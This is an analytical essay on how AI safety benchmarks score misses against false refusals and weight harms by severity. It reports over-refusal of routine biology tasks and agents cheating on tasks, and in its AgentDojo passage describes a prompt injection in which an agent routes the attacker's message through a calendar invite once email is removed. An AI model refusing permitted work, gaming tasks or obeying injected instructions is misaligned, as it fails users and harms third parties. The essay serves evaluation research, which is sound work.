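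Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one try per request, the stricter judge found no successes. With 100 tries, it found at least one success for half of the requests, though the researchers informally put the share at about 42%. They ran the experiments once, on small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. Still, a test that tries each request only once can miss many failures that an attacker would find by repeating the requests.

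Human labelers don't share one definition of a miss either. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions would have failed. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted nonworking steps as a success for weapons and hacking, but required a plausible harmful effect for fake news. That rule is reasonable, but it makes severity part of the definition of a miss, which readers can't see from the final percentage.

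### The case for simple pass rates

Pass rates are easy to measure, and a developer can rerun the same requests with the same judge after every change to a model. If the rate suddenly falls, something has probably gone wrong, regardless of how the rate relates to deaths or financial losses. Pass rates also don't require severity weights, which would be hard to agree on. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. Experts would probably disagree far more about the expected deaths from one answer on virology.

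Equal weights also make better use of a small test, because a severity-weighted score can depend almost entirely on one answer. If models that fail more often on some requests also tend to fail more often on others, the plain pass rate may rank models more reliably than the weighted score, even though it doesn't estimate expected harm.

The refusal rates that Yu and colleagues reproduce give this argument some support. They cover 20 models from 2023 and 2024. In 161 of the 190 possible pairs, one model refused at least as often as the other in all four categories, so any set of exposure and severity weights for the categories would give the same order. Large differences also tend to remain when the judge changes. All of Wan and colleagues' judges rated an attack that disables refusals inside the model far above one that adds a string of characters to the prompt, and the same model was the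 most vulnerable under all three of Nguyen and colleagues' procedures.

This favors publishing a pass rate for each category over publishing a single overall rate. Separate rates let readers apply their own weights, much as a cost curve keeps error rates apart from costs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity, the attacker's effort and sensitivity to settings separately, and warn that one combined score can hide these measures. Anyone who combines the categories, as designers of public safety indices must, has to choose weights.

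Reporting a separate rate for each category still doesn't show how a model handles the most severe requests. In 29 of the 190 pairs of models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which model ranks higher depends on how the categories are weighted. The four categories don't include biological weapons or cyberattacks, and each mixes mild requests with severe ones. A model that refuses more often than another in all four could still be the one that helps with the most severe request.

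## The public safety indices of December 2026: which weights they choose

In the first days of December 2026, several organisations published new public safety rankings of AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in breaking AI safeguards, reports each hazard separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single score makes it easy to choose a model, but its designers have to decide how much answering a harmful request should count relative to refusing a harmless one, and how much weight to give each hazard.

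### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index combines five tests. Four are versions of public benchmarks (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreaks are used. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, as Scale Labs explains on the test's leaderboard, so the test measures both how often a model answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

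The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as offensive hacking, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. This should remove much of the padding in older lists, such as requests for tips on dating apps. The remaining requests can still differ greatly in severity, because people can fully agree that two things are wrong even when one does a thousand times more damage than the other. If severity follows a Pareto distribution, the remaining requests are as unequal as the full list was.

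Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters. A motivated attacker would do the same, so the comparison is a fair guide to harm, but it is partly a comparison of filtered systems with unfiltered ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst on Gray Swan's tracker.

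The index takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, to avoid rewarding a model that refuses everything. That phrase could describe several formulas, which give different weights to complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### An index as one point on a cost curve

Let $M$ be a model's miss rate, $F$ its false refusal rate and $w$ the weight on refusals. If the mean is arithmetic, the score is

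$$I=w(1-M)+(1-w)(1-F)=1-\bigl[wM+(1-w)F\bigr]$$

The expression in square brackets is the normalised expected cost from Drummond and Holte's cost curves, with $w$ in place of PC(+). The score is therefore one minus the height of the model's cost line at the single point PC(+) = $w$, and the ranking holds for users whose own PC(+) is close to $w$.

The weight implies a definite cost ratio for any given share $p$ of harmful requests. Setting PC(+) equal to $w$ and solving gives

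$$\frac{C(\text{miss})}{C(\text{false refusal})}=\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Weight on refusals | One request in 100 is harmful | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2/3 | 200 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 3/4 | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 9/10 | 900 | 9,000 | 900,000 |

Each entry is the approximate number of false refusals that do as much harm as one miss. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a weight of two thirds makes a miss as bad as 2,000 false refusals, although it looks like a mild preference for refusals. Even that weight may be far too low for the harms in this index. If a false refusal does $1 of harm and the average miss does $1 million, the right weight for the same share of harmful requests is 0.999, and false refusals hardly affect the score.

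The choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. The strict and lenient models from the credit comparison score equally at a weight of about 0.68. At 0.6, the lenient model leads by 92.8 to 90.8 out of 100, while at 0.75 the strict model leads by 93.5 to 91.8.

No choice of $w$ fully accounts for severity, because $w$ sets only the position on the horizontal axis. The right end of each line is still the plain miss rate, in which help with a nerve agent counts the same as help with a simple hacking script.

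### Other kinds of mean

HiveTrace, which ranks safety filters, uses a harmonic mean. Write $R=1-M$ for the refusal rate and $C=1-F$ for the compliance rate. The weighted version is

$$H=\left(\frac{w}{R}+\frac{1-w}{C}\right)^{-1}$$

HiveTrace gives the two sides equal weight, so $w$ is one half.

No fixed ratio between the loss from answering a harmful request and the loss from refusing a harmless one reproduces this score. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones, while another refuses 50% and answers 90%. Both have a harmonic mean of 0.643. If each request goes to one of the two at random with equal probability, the combined system refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, so its harmonic mean is 0.70. But at any fixed ratio, its expected loss is the average of the two models' losses. A ratio that made the two models tie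 would therefore make the combined system tie with them, but the harmonic mean ranks it higher. The same argument works for any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, because $1/x$ is strictly convex for positive $x$.

Differentiating $H$ gives the rate at which it trades refusals against compliance:

$$\frac{\partial H/\partial R}{\partial H/\partial C}=\frac{w}{1-w}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

With equal weights, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones gains about as much from one more point of refusal as from one more point of compliance. If the model refused only 40% of harmful requests, a point of refusal would add nearly six times as much as a point of compliance. Each failure to refuse therefore lowers the score more for a model that already fails often, although the harm an attack does to its victim doesn't depend on the model's refusal rate.

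A harmonic mean is attractive because it gives a model that refuses everything a score of zero, while an arithmetic mean gives it $w$. Zero seems about right for most purposes. But if misses are bad enough, refusing everything has the lowest expected loss, and a harmonic mean still scores it zero at any weight.

### Cost lines for six models

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench and XSTest scores for six models of 2025. The miss rate is one minus the HarmBench score. The false refusal rate is only roughly one minus the XSTest score, because XSTest also includes some unsafe prompts. The last two columns show what each model would score on an arithmetic index.

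| Model | False refusals (left end of line) | Misses (right end) | Index, $w=0.5$ | Index, $w=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% | 2% | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 35% | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3% | 34% | 81.5 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 53% | 71.0 | 51.8 |
| Grok-4 | 3% | 60% | 68.5 | 45.7 |

In nine of the 15 pairs, one model does at least as well as the other on both errors, so no weight reverses their order. In another five, the two models' lines cross at a PC(+) below 0.25, outside the range of any index that favours refusals. The lines for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cross at about 0.06. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, Gemini is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 60 times as bad as a false refusal.

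Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are the only pair that swaps places when the weight on misses rises above one half. On these rounded figures, they swap at exactly two thirds. They differ by one percentage point on misses and two on false refusals, so their order could easily be due to sampling error. With equal weights, the harmonic mean puts Llama ahead by less than a tenth of a point, while the arithmetic mean puts Gemini ahead by half a point.

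So the choice of weight hardly matters for these six models. One reason is that they all scored between 95% and 99% on XSTest, which was too easy to separate them. Harder tests of harmless requests produce a much wider spread. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

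Many of these systems refused routine work about as often as hazardous work, or more often. A cost plot makes clear how bad that is. If a system refuses harmless requests at least as often as harmful ones, then $F\ge 1-M$, and the height of its line at any point $x$ satisfies

$$Mx+F(1-x)\;\ge\;Mx+(1-M)(1-x)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of $x$ and $1-x$, the costs of helping with everything and of refusing everything. At every cost ratio, one of these two trivial policies does at least as well as the system. The hazards in this test are hard to spot by design, so the result doesn't apply to open requests for a weapon. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model on the test, so ranking developers by older, easier tests may not predict who does well on harder ones.

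### Whether rankings agree across hazards

How an index weights hazards against each other is a separate problem from how it weights misses against false refusals. An index that averages scores on biological weapons, hacking and fraud gives a point on each the same value. This does not distort the ranking if the same models do best on every hazard.

Gray Swan's figures for three models released in November 2026 agree completely. The chemical and biological tests measure the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. The third test measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, which is a failure of the model rather than misuse by a person.

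| Hazard | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Any positive weights put these models in the same order, but the weights affect the size of the gap. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 4.1 times GPT-6.2 Astra's on chemical weapons and 2.1 times on biological weapons, so the ratio of their weighted sums is between 2.1 and 4.1. If misses within each test are unrelated to severity, a tester can estimate the ratio of harms to within a factor of two without knowing the relative severity of the two hazards.

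Three models, two of them from the same company, are a weak test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader one. It describes a public dashboard built around the four risks that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises. The dashboard uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks to score 18 models from nine companies. Each company's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the four risks. Anthropic ranks first and Mistral last on all four, and the rank correlation between any two risks is between 0.91 and 0.98.

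The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives AIR-Bench scores in four categories for eight models from 2025, extending the earlier comparison of 20 older models. The table applies the same count of pairs to the newer data.

| Data | Pairs | Pairs that no weights can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, 20 models of 2023 and 2024 | 190 | 161 (85%) |
| AIR-Bench, eight models of 2025 | 28 | 23 (82%) |
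| EU dashboard, nine companies | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Gray Swan, three models of 2026 | 3 | 3 |

Weighting hazards equally does not distort the order of roughly five in six pairs in the ranking. The exceptions tend to be neighbours. On the dashboard, for example, OpenAI leads xAI by 17 points on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while xAI leads by three points on cyberattacks.

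The agreement probably reflects a general tendency to refuse. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models for the UK's AI Security Institute. Three factors explained most of the differences between models, and they interpret these as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and sensitivity to harm that depends on context. On several of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the full score.

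Ten items are enough to estimate the average, but a score that ten items can reproduce would barely change after a severe failure on one narrow kind of request. Even if a model refuses ten requests in a row from the worst class, it could still fail to refuse up to 26% of such requests, at 95% confidence. Agreement between broad categories is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the worst requests within them. The scores also change over time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that results on its biology test change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

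### Which cyber requests get through

Scale AI, which tests models for their developers, goes further than most in separating mild failures from severe ones. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), graders first score how harmful the request is, without considering the answer. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to doing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation of ransomware would still have to write the code, while a user given working ransomware would only need a target. The two scores together determine which of three grades each failure gets. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim.

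In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 cyber prompts against six models. An AI judge marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which has open weights, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A medium-severity violation and a critical one count equally in these rates. Each of the best two models produced at most 18 violations across eight kinds of attack, too few to judge reliably which of the two fails on worse requests.

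Oathout and colleagues argue that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain a port scan, since the attacker can turn to a more permissive model. For severity weights, this means the harm from a miss depends on how other models would respond to the same prompt. If an open model answers it equally well, a closed model's miss adds little harm. The misses that matter most are on prompts that every freely available model refuses or can't answer, and an average over all 1,849 prompts doesn't distinguish these from the rest.

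Arena, a company that ranks chatbots by users' votes, picked 735 requests for cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real user conversations, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models working as agents in a sealed environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with fraud requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). If the two kinds of request were equally common, cyberattacks would still do more expected harm as long as the average cyberattack request was at least 1.7 times as severe as the average fraud request.

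Asking five times raised the share of requests with at least one success to 28.8% on average, and to 68.3% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. If that model had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each try, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. Its misses must therefore cluster on certain requests, while it refuses others consistently. Misses can be correlated with severity only if some requests are more likely to produce them than others, but Arena's rates don't show the direction of any correlation.

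### Average and worst case

Users of the EU dashboard can switch from an average to a worst-case score. Emmerson and colleagues reword each item, change its tone or framing, ask the model to reconsider, and place the request in a simulated workplace. The average score includes all these versions. The worst-case score is the average of the lowest results for each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
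|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Switching rules lowered scores by between 15 and 37 points and revealed a large difference between Gemma and Llama 3.1, whose averages were equal. Yet it reversed the order of only five of the 153 pairs among the 18 models. The choice of rule therefore matters little for ranking models, but it does matter for estimating how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

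Some of the fall is arithmetic. A model that failed each of five versions independently 10% of the time would average 90 and have a worst-case score of 59, even with no particular weakness. Some may also come from rewrites that changed the request. A human rater judged that 83% of sampled rewrites kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

The worst-case score is based on the wording that works best against each item. Every item has equal weight, so the worst wording of a mild request counts as much as the worst wording of a severe one. Despite its name, the score does not account for severity.

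The dashboard does let users bring in one rough indicator of severity, the model's capability. With a safety score $s$ and a capability score $c$, both out of 100, the combined score is

$$s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

The formula doesn't track expected harm, although penalizing capability is sensible, since a more capable model can do more damage when it helps. Suppose harm is proportional to the failure rate times capability, or $(100-s)\,c$. A model with perfect safety and a capability of 60 then does no harm, but it scores only 63 at $w=0.5$. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 20 does some harm and scores 80. Multiplying the failure rate by capability would rank the two models correctly.

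### When a critical component gets worse

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) examines a similar problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual measure counts wrong characters, so a typo in a paragraph weighs as much as an error that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar sets out formal limits on compensatory scoring, in which a high score on one component offsets a low score on another.

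The central point takes only a few lines to prove. Let the score be $S=\sum_k w_kq_k$, with positive weights $w_k$ on component results $q_k$. Suppose the critical component $c$ falls by $\delta$ and another component $j$ rises by $\varepsilon$. The score changes by

$$w_j\,\varepsilon-w_c\,\delta$$

This is positive whenever $\varepsilon>(w_c/w_j)\,\delta$. If any other component has room to improve, the average can rise despite a small enough fall in the critical component, however large the critical component's weight.

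The average can rise even when the score on one test falls substantially. Suppose an index weights five misuse tests equally. If the refusal rate on biological weapons drops from 99% to 94% while the other four each rise by two points, the average rises by 0.6 points, but misses on biological weapons become six times as common. If that test accounts for 91% of total severity, as the worst request did in the list of 100, the severity-weighted miss rate rises by more than four percentage points.

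An index can reasonably let a better score in one category offset a worse score in another. Expected harm is also a weighted sum, so a large enough improvement on fraud can outweigh a slightly higher risk elsewhere. This becomes a problem when the weights have little to do with exposure and severity.

Lonkar proposes gates instead. A system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its critical errors stays below a limit fixed in advance, whatever its average score. A system can't pass a strict gate on a small test, even if it makes no errors. Passing a 1% limit on the worst class of misuse would take the 299 clean requests calculated earlier. Somebody still has to choose the limit based on severity, but they don't have to decide how many frauds are as bad as one biological attack.

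## Expected Harm and graded scales: attempts to weight each failure

To estimate total harm, we have to decide how much worse some failures are than others. Most benchmarks don't distinguish levels of severity. A few researchers have graded individual failures by how easily a user could carry out the harm, what an AI agent did, or how dangerous an answer was. Their scales all have only a handful of levels, which limits how much the grades can change the result.

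### Severity times the chance of execution

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that safety tests ignore whether a user could act on a model's answer. They propose a metric with the same name as the paper:

$$\text{Expected Harm}=\text{severity}\times\Pr(\text{execution}\mid\text{response})$$

Severity here means the harm if the user succeeds. In earlier sections, "severity" already accounted for people who ask and then do nothing, so it was close to the product used here. Calculating a total for a model would still require the exposure of each request and the probability of a miss.

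Nobody can observe the probability of execution directly, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a decreasing function of cost, which includes expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. Cost level 1 covers tasks that require basic internet skills at most, such as writing a threatening message. Level 5 covers biological weapons and fusion bombs. The definition does not specify the function, so a cost of 4 could mean a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of execution.

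An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned both labels. On 115 prompts that people had labelled for cost, it chose the same level as they did 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues adapted the severity levels from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Common scams are level 2, help with chemical or biological weapons is level 3, and threats to civilisation are level 5.

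Chen and colleagues then measured miss rates on Sorry-Bench, a public list of harmful requests. In their example, a gpt-oss model (the text and the caption disagree about which size) helped with 6.9% of severity level 3 requests at cost level 1, 1.1% at level 2 and none at level 5. A model should refuse lower-cost requests more firmly, because at equal severity they are more likely to end in harm, but this model refused them less often. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "inverse risk calibration" and attribute it to current models generally. They also found that attackers can exploit it to make existing jailbreaks up to twice as successful.

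The same results show that misses on this list were concentrated among the mild requests. Miss rates at severity level 1 ranged from 5.6% to 59%, depending on cost, while no cell at level 5 exceeded 2%. But if each level were ten times as severe as the one below, a 2% miss rate at level 5 would still do over 300 times as much harm per request as a 59% miss rate at level 1.

### Whether a severe but unlikely request matters more

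Multiplying by likelihood gives more weight to easy, common harms, and multiplying by severity gives more weight to rare ones. The product depends on which of the two varies more. Imagine one request for each tenfold step in severity, with likelihoods that follow a power law with tail index $\alpha$. A harm of size $x$ then has a likelihood proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and the product is proportional to

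$$x\times x^{-\alpha}=x^{1-\alpha}$$

Each tenfold increase in severity multiplies the product of severity and likelihood by $10^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. For deaths in terrorist attacks, $\alpha$ is 1.38 and the factor is 0.42, so milder, likelier harms matter more. For data breaches, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the factor is 2, so severe, unlikely harms matter more. Refusing severe requests more firmly is therefore a miscalibration in the first case but a sound policy in the second.

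Those indices are only a rough guide to requests, but comparing extremes gives some idea of the scale. The epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 4.9 million people on average, and the knife attacks in the terrorism data killed or injured 2.4. A request about a pandemic pathogen would have to be about two million times less likely to end in such an outcome for the two to have equal expected harm. If the chances were one in 100,000 for the pathogen and one in 100 for the knife attack, the expected casualties would be 49 and 0.024. If casualties were replaced with severity scores of 5 for the pathogen and 1 for the knife attack, the knife attack's expected harm would be 200 times higher than the pathogen's.

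Chen and colleagues' own labels have this weakness. On Sorry-Bench, severity averages 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.61, while cost averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.07. Cost also varies more than severity on the other three benchmarks they labelled. Because severity varies so little, the product of severity and likelihood will mostly follow cost, unless likelihood falls only slowly as cost rises.

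Their comparison also probably does not hold severity fixed. Level 3 includes both advanced hacking techniques and help with nuclear weapons, and the examples that define the highest cost level are among the most severe harms. Within one severity level, the requests rated highest on cost are probably also the most severe. A model that responded only to severity would then produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

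Their study of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, suggests something similar. They trained a simple classifier to detect refusal in the model's internal activations. The classifier's signal was far stronger for severe requests than for mild ones, but it had no steady relation to cost. It was about 80 at cost level 5, about 62 at level 1 and in the low 40s at levels 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent cost. If that is right, severity is the simplest explanation for the firm refusals of costly requests. The two scales overlap further because the labelling model is instructed to consider expertise and real-world feasibility when it grades severity. Multiplying severity by likelihood therefore partly counts feasibility twice.

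A different problem is that the metric uses the chance of execution after the model has helped. The harm that the model adds depends on the increase in that chance:

$$\text{severity}\times\bigl[\Pr(\text{execution}\mid\text{help})-\Pr(\text{execution}\mid\text{refusal})\bigr]$$

Chen and colleagues give a random stabbing as an example of an easily executed threat. Nobody needs an AI model for that, so the difference in brackets is close to zero even though the likelihood is high. Some easily executed harms, such as writing thousands of scam messages, depend on AI help, but ease of execution alone isn't enough to identify them.

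If real harms are anywhere near as unequal as those in the records of epidemics, severe but unlikely requests do seem to deserve firmer refusals. Chen and colleagues make a stronger case about what tests contain. Unsafe prompts in two large collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while prompts in four common benchmarks had costs about 1.5 times as high. A developer who tunes a model on those benchmarks may neglect the low-cost requests that arrive every day.

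### Grading what an agent did

An AI agent can send emails and delete files, so its log contains actions that a tester can grade. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded agents' actions in AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an attacker hides instructions in documents that the agent reads. AgentDojo's own score records only whether the attacker's goal was met. For each log, Owiredu-Ashley's program finds the worst action that served the attacker and places it on a seven-level scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, with no defence and with "spotlighting", which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions.

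| Level | Worst outcome | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| L1 | Attempt blocked | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | Reaches another person or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| L5 | Gives somebody new access | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | Chain of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 |

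The other three models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, stayed at L0 throughout.

Another defence removed dangerous tools from the agent's menu. In a separate set of 55 episodes, it cut GPT-4o mini's attack success rate from 40% to zero. Yet one defended episode reached L4. The agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event that carried the message. AgentDojo checked only for an email and counted the episode as a successful defence. Its check also missed cases without the defence, counting 22 successful attacks when 27 of the 55 episodes reached L3 or L4. Removing the tools still looks like an excellent defence, but it left one harmful episode, down from 27, where AgentDojo reported none.

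Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks it failed to stop became more dangerous. Two extra episodes are weak evidence for that, because a split at least this unfavourable to spotlighting would occur by chance about three times in ten even if it had no effect on such outcomes.

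Even if the counts are exactly right, they don't determine whether spotlighting helps. Suppose each level is $r$ times as bad as the one below, and give L3 a weight of 1. The total harm is $4+30r+r^3$ without the defence and $4+24r+r^2+2r^3$ with it. The two are equal when

$$6r=r^2+r^3$$

which gives $r=2$. Spotlighting reduces harm if each level is less than twice as bad as the one below and increases it if the steps are larger. With the level numbers themselves as weights, total harm falls from 138 to 125. With tenfold steps it rises from 1,304 to 2,344. The scale specifies only the order of the levels, so either conclusion is consistent with it.

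Owiredu-Ashley also asked three language models to grade 188 of the logs from a plain description of each step. They chose the same level as the program in 86% to 97% of cases, but all three models graded every L6 episode as L4. There were only three such episodes, so the mistake hardly affects the agreement figures. If each level is weighted ten times as heavily as the one below, though, the mistake would leave out about four fifths of the total harm in the table.

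### Grading how dangerous an answer is

OpenAI has used grades of severity in training as well as in testing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The newer method judges the answer, so a model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details. It scores each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

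$$r=h\times s$$

A clear or severe violation of policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. Training therefore penalises a serious violation more than a slight one, but the penalty stops growing once the score reaches 0. An answer with $h=1$ and a 1% chance of a severe violation has an expected reward of 0.99, while a perfectly safe answer with $h=0.98$ has a reward of 0.98. The riskier answer gets the higher expected reward whether the violation would help a shoplifter or somebody planning a biological attack.

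To test the result, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harmfulness of unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it graded 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, as moderate or high. For GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, the figure was 14.7%, of which 3.7 percentage points were high. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3.

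Human reviewers saw the same improvement on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 15% of o3's answers unsafe and 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a fall of one third. The share in the worst of their four categories fell by half, so a plain miss rate would have understated the gain. The two production models differed in many ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in safety method. Between those two models, the unsafe share fell from 13% to 10%, and the share in the worst category fell by a third. On openly malicious requests for illicit help, their automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers under the new method, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. If so, the plain miss rate may have risen while expected harm fell.

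The four grades combine severity and likelihood using rules rather than multiplying them. An answer is "high" if the worst outcome is severe, and "negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely. An answer that could help cause a pandemic, but almost certainly won't, fits both descriptions. If severity is heavy-tailed, such answers may account for most of the expected harm.

### The largest correction a scale allows

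Using grades as weights can change a miss rate only by a limited factor. Let $w_i$ be the weight on request $i$, $\bar w$ the mean weight and $w_{\max}$ the largest. No weight exceeds the largest, so

$$\frac{\sum_i p_iw_i}{\sum_i w_i}\;\le\;\frac{w_{\max}\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{w_{\max}}{\bar w}\,\bar p$$

Weighting failures by severity can multiply the miss rate by at most $w_{\max}/\bar w$, the largest weight divided by the mean weight. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues labelled have mean severities of 2.2 to 2.4, so a scale that ends at 5 can raise their miss rates by a factor of at most 2.3. The largest weight is five times the smallest, so two models with the same plain miss rate can differ by at most a factor of five after weighting. However accurate the grades are, this scale can't show a thousandfold difference in harm.

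Suppose an expert correctly ranks the three kinds of request in the earlier list of 100 and grades them 1, 3 and 5. Model A, which helps with ten mild requests, gets a weighted miss rate of 8.2%, while Model B, which helps only with the worst one, gets 4.1%. B still looks twice as safe as A, although it does a thousand times as much harm.

A thesis on building regulations provides a measured example. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested an AI assistant on 150 questions about British building rules. Wrong answers had a weight of 3 on the 93 questions that concerned life safety, 2 on the 50 about compliance and 1 on the seven general ones. The weights add up to 386, so the largest possible ratio of the weighted error rate to the plain one is

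$$\frac{3}{386/150}=1.166$$

The ratio averaged 1.038 across the test runs, so weighting changed the error rate by about 4%. It could have raised the rate by at most 17%. He reports this limit beside the result, which few researchers do. Without it, a reader might take the small change as evidence that errors were spread evenly between dangerous and harmless questions, even though the weights could hardly have shown anything else.

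Larger weights would not have helped He much, because 62% of the questions were already in the top class. Even with zero weight on the other classes, the ratio could not exceed 150/93, or 1.61. Severity weights can change a result greatly only if the top class is much more severe than the rest and contains a small share of the questions.

### Logarithmic levels

Earthquake magnitudes avoid this limit because each step stands for a fixed multiple, and a misuse scale could do the same. Level 0 might mean an expected loss of $1 to $10 per answer, level 1 a loss of $10 to $100, and so on. The weight for level $k$ is then proportional to $10^k$, so five levels cover a ten-thousandfold range. The 100 requests in the list would fall at levels 0, 2 and 4, and the weighted miss rates would return to 0.09% for Model A and 91% for Model B.

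The tester has to convert levels back into amounts before averaging, because averaging the level numbers would remove the heavy tail, as happened with the copyright awards. The exact amount assigned to a level with an upper limit matters much less. If severities within a tenfold band follow a power law with an index between 0.5 and 2, their mean is between 1.8 and 3.2 times the band's lower edge.

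Existing severity labels can't simply be treated as logarithmic, because raters who agree on the order of hazards may still disagree on how much worse one is than another. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and other embodied agents, had two language models rate hazards from 1 to 10. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94, and people agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. But the rank correlation would be the same even if one rater's 10 meant ten injuries and the other's meant ten million. A grader using a logarithmic scale has to estimate deaths or dollars, which is harder than judging which of two hazards is worse.

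Rating mistakes also matter more on a logarithmic scale. In He's study, a blind second rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.226. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a disagreement changes a question's weight by a factor of three at most, but with tenfold steps, each of the 59 disagreements would change it by a factor of ten or a hundred.

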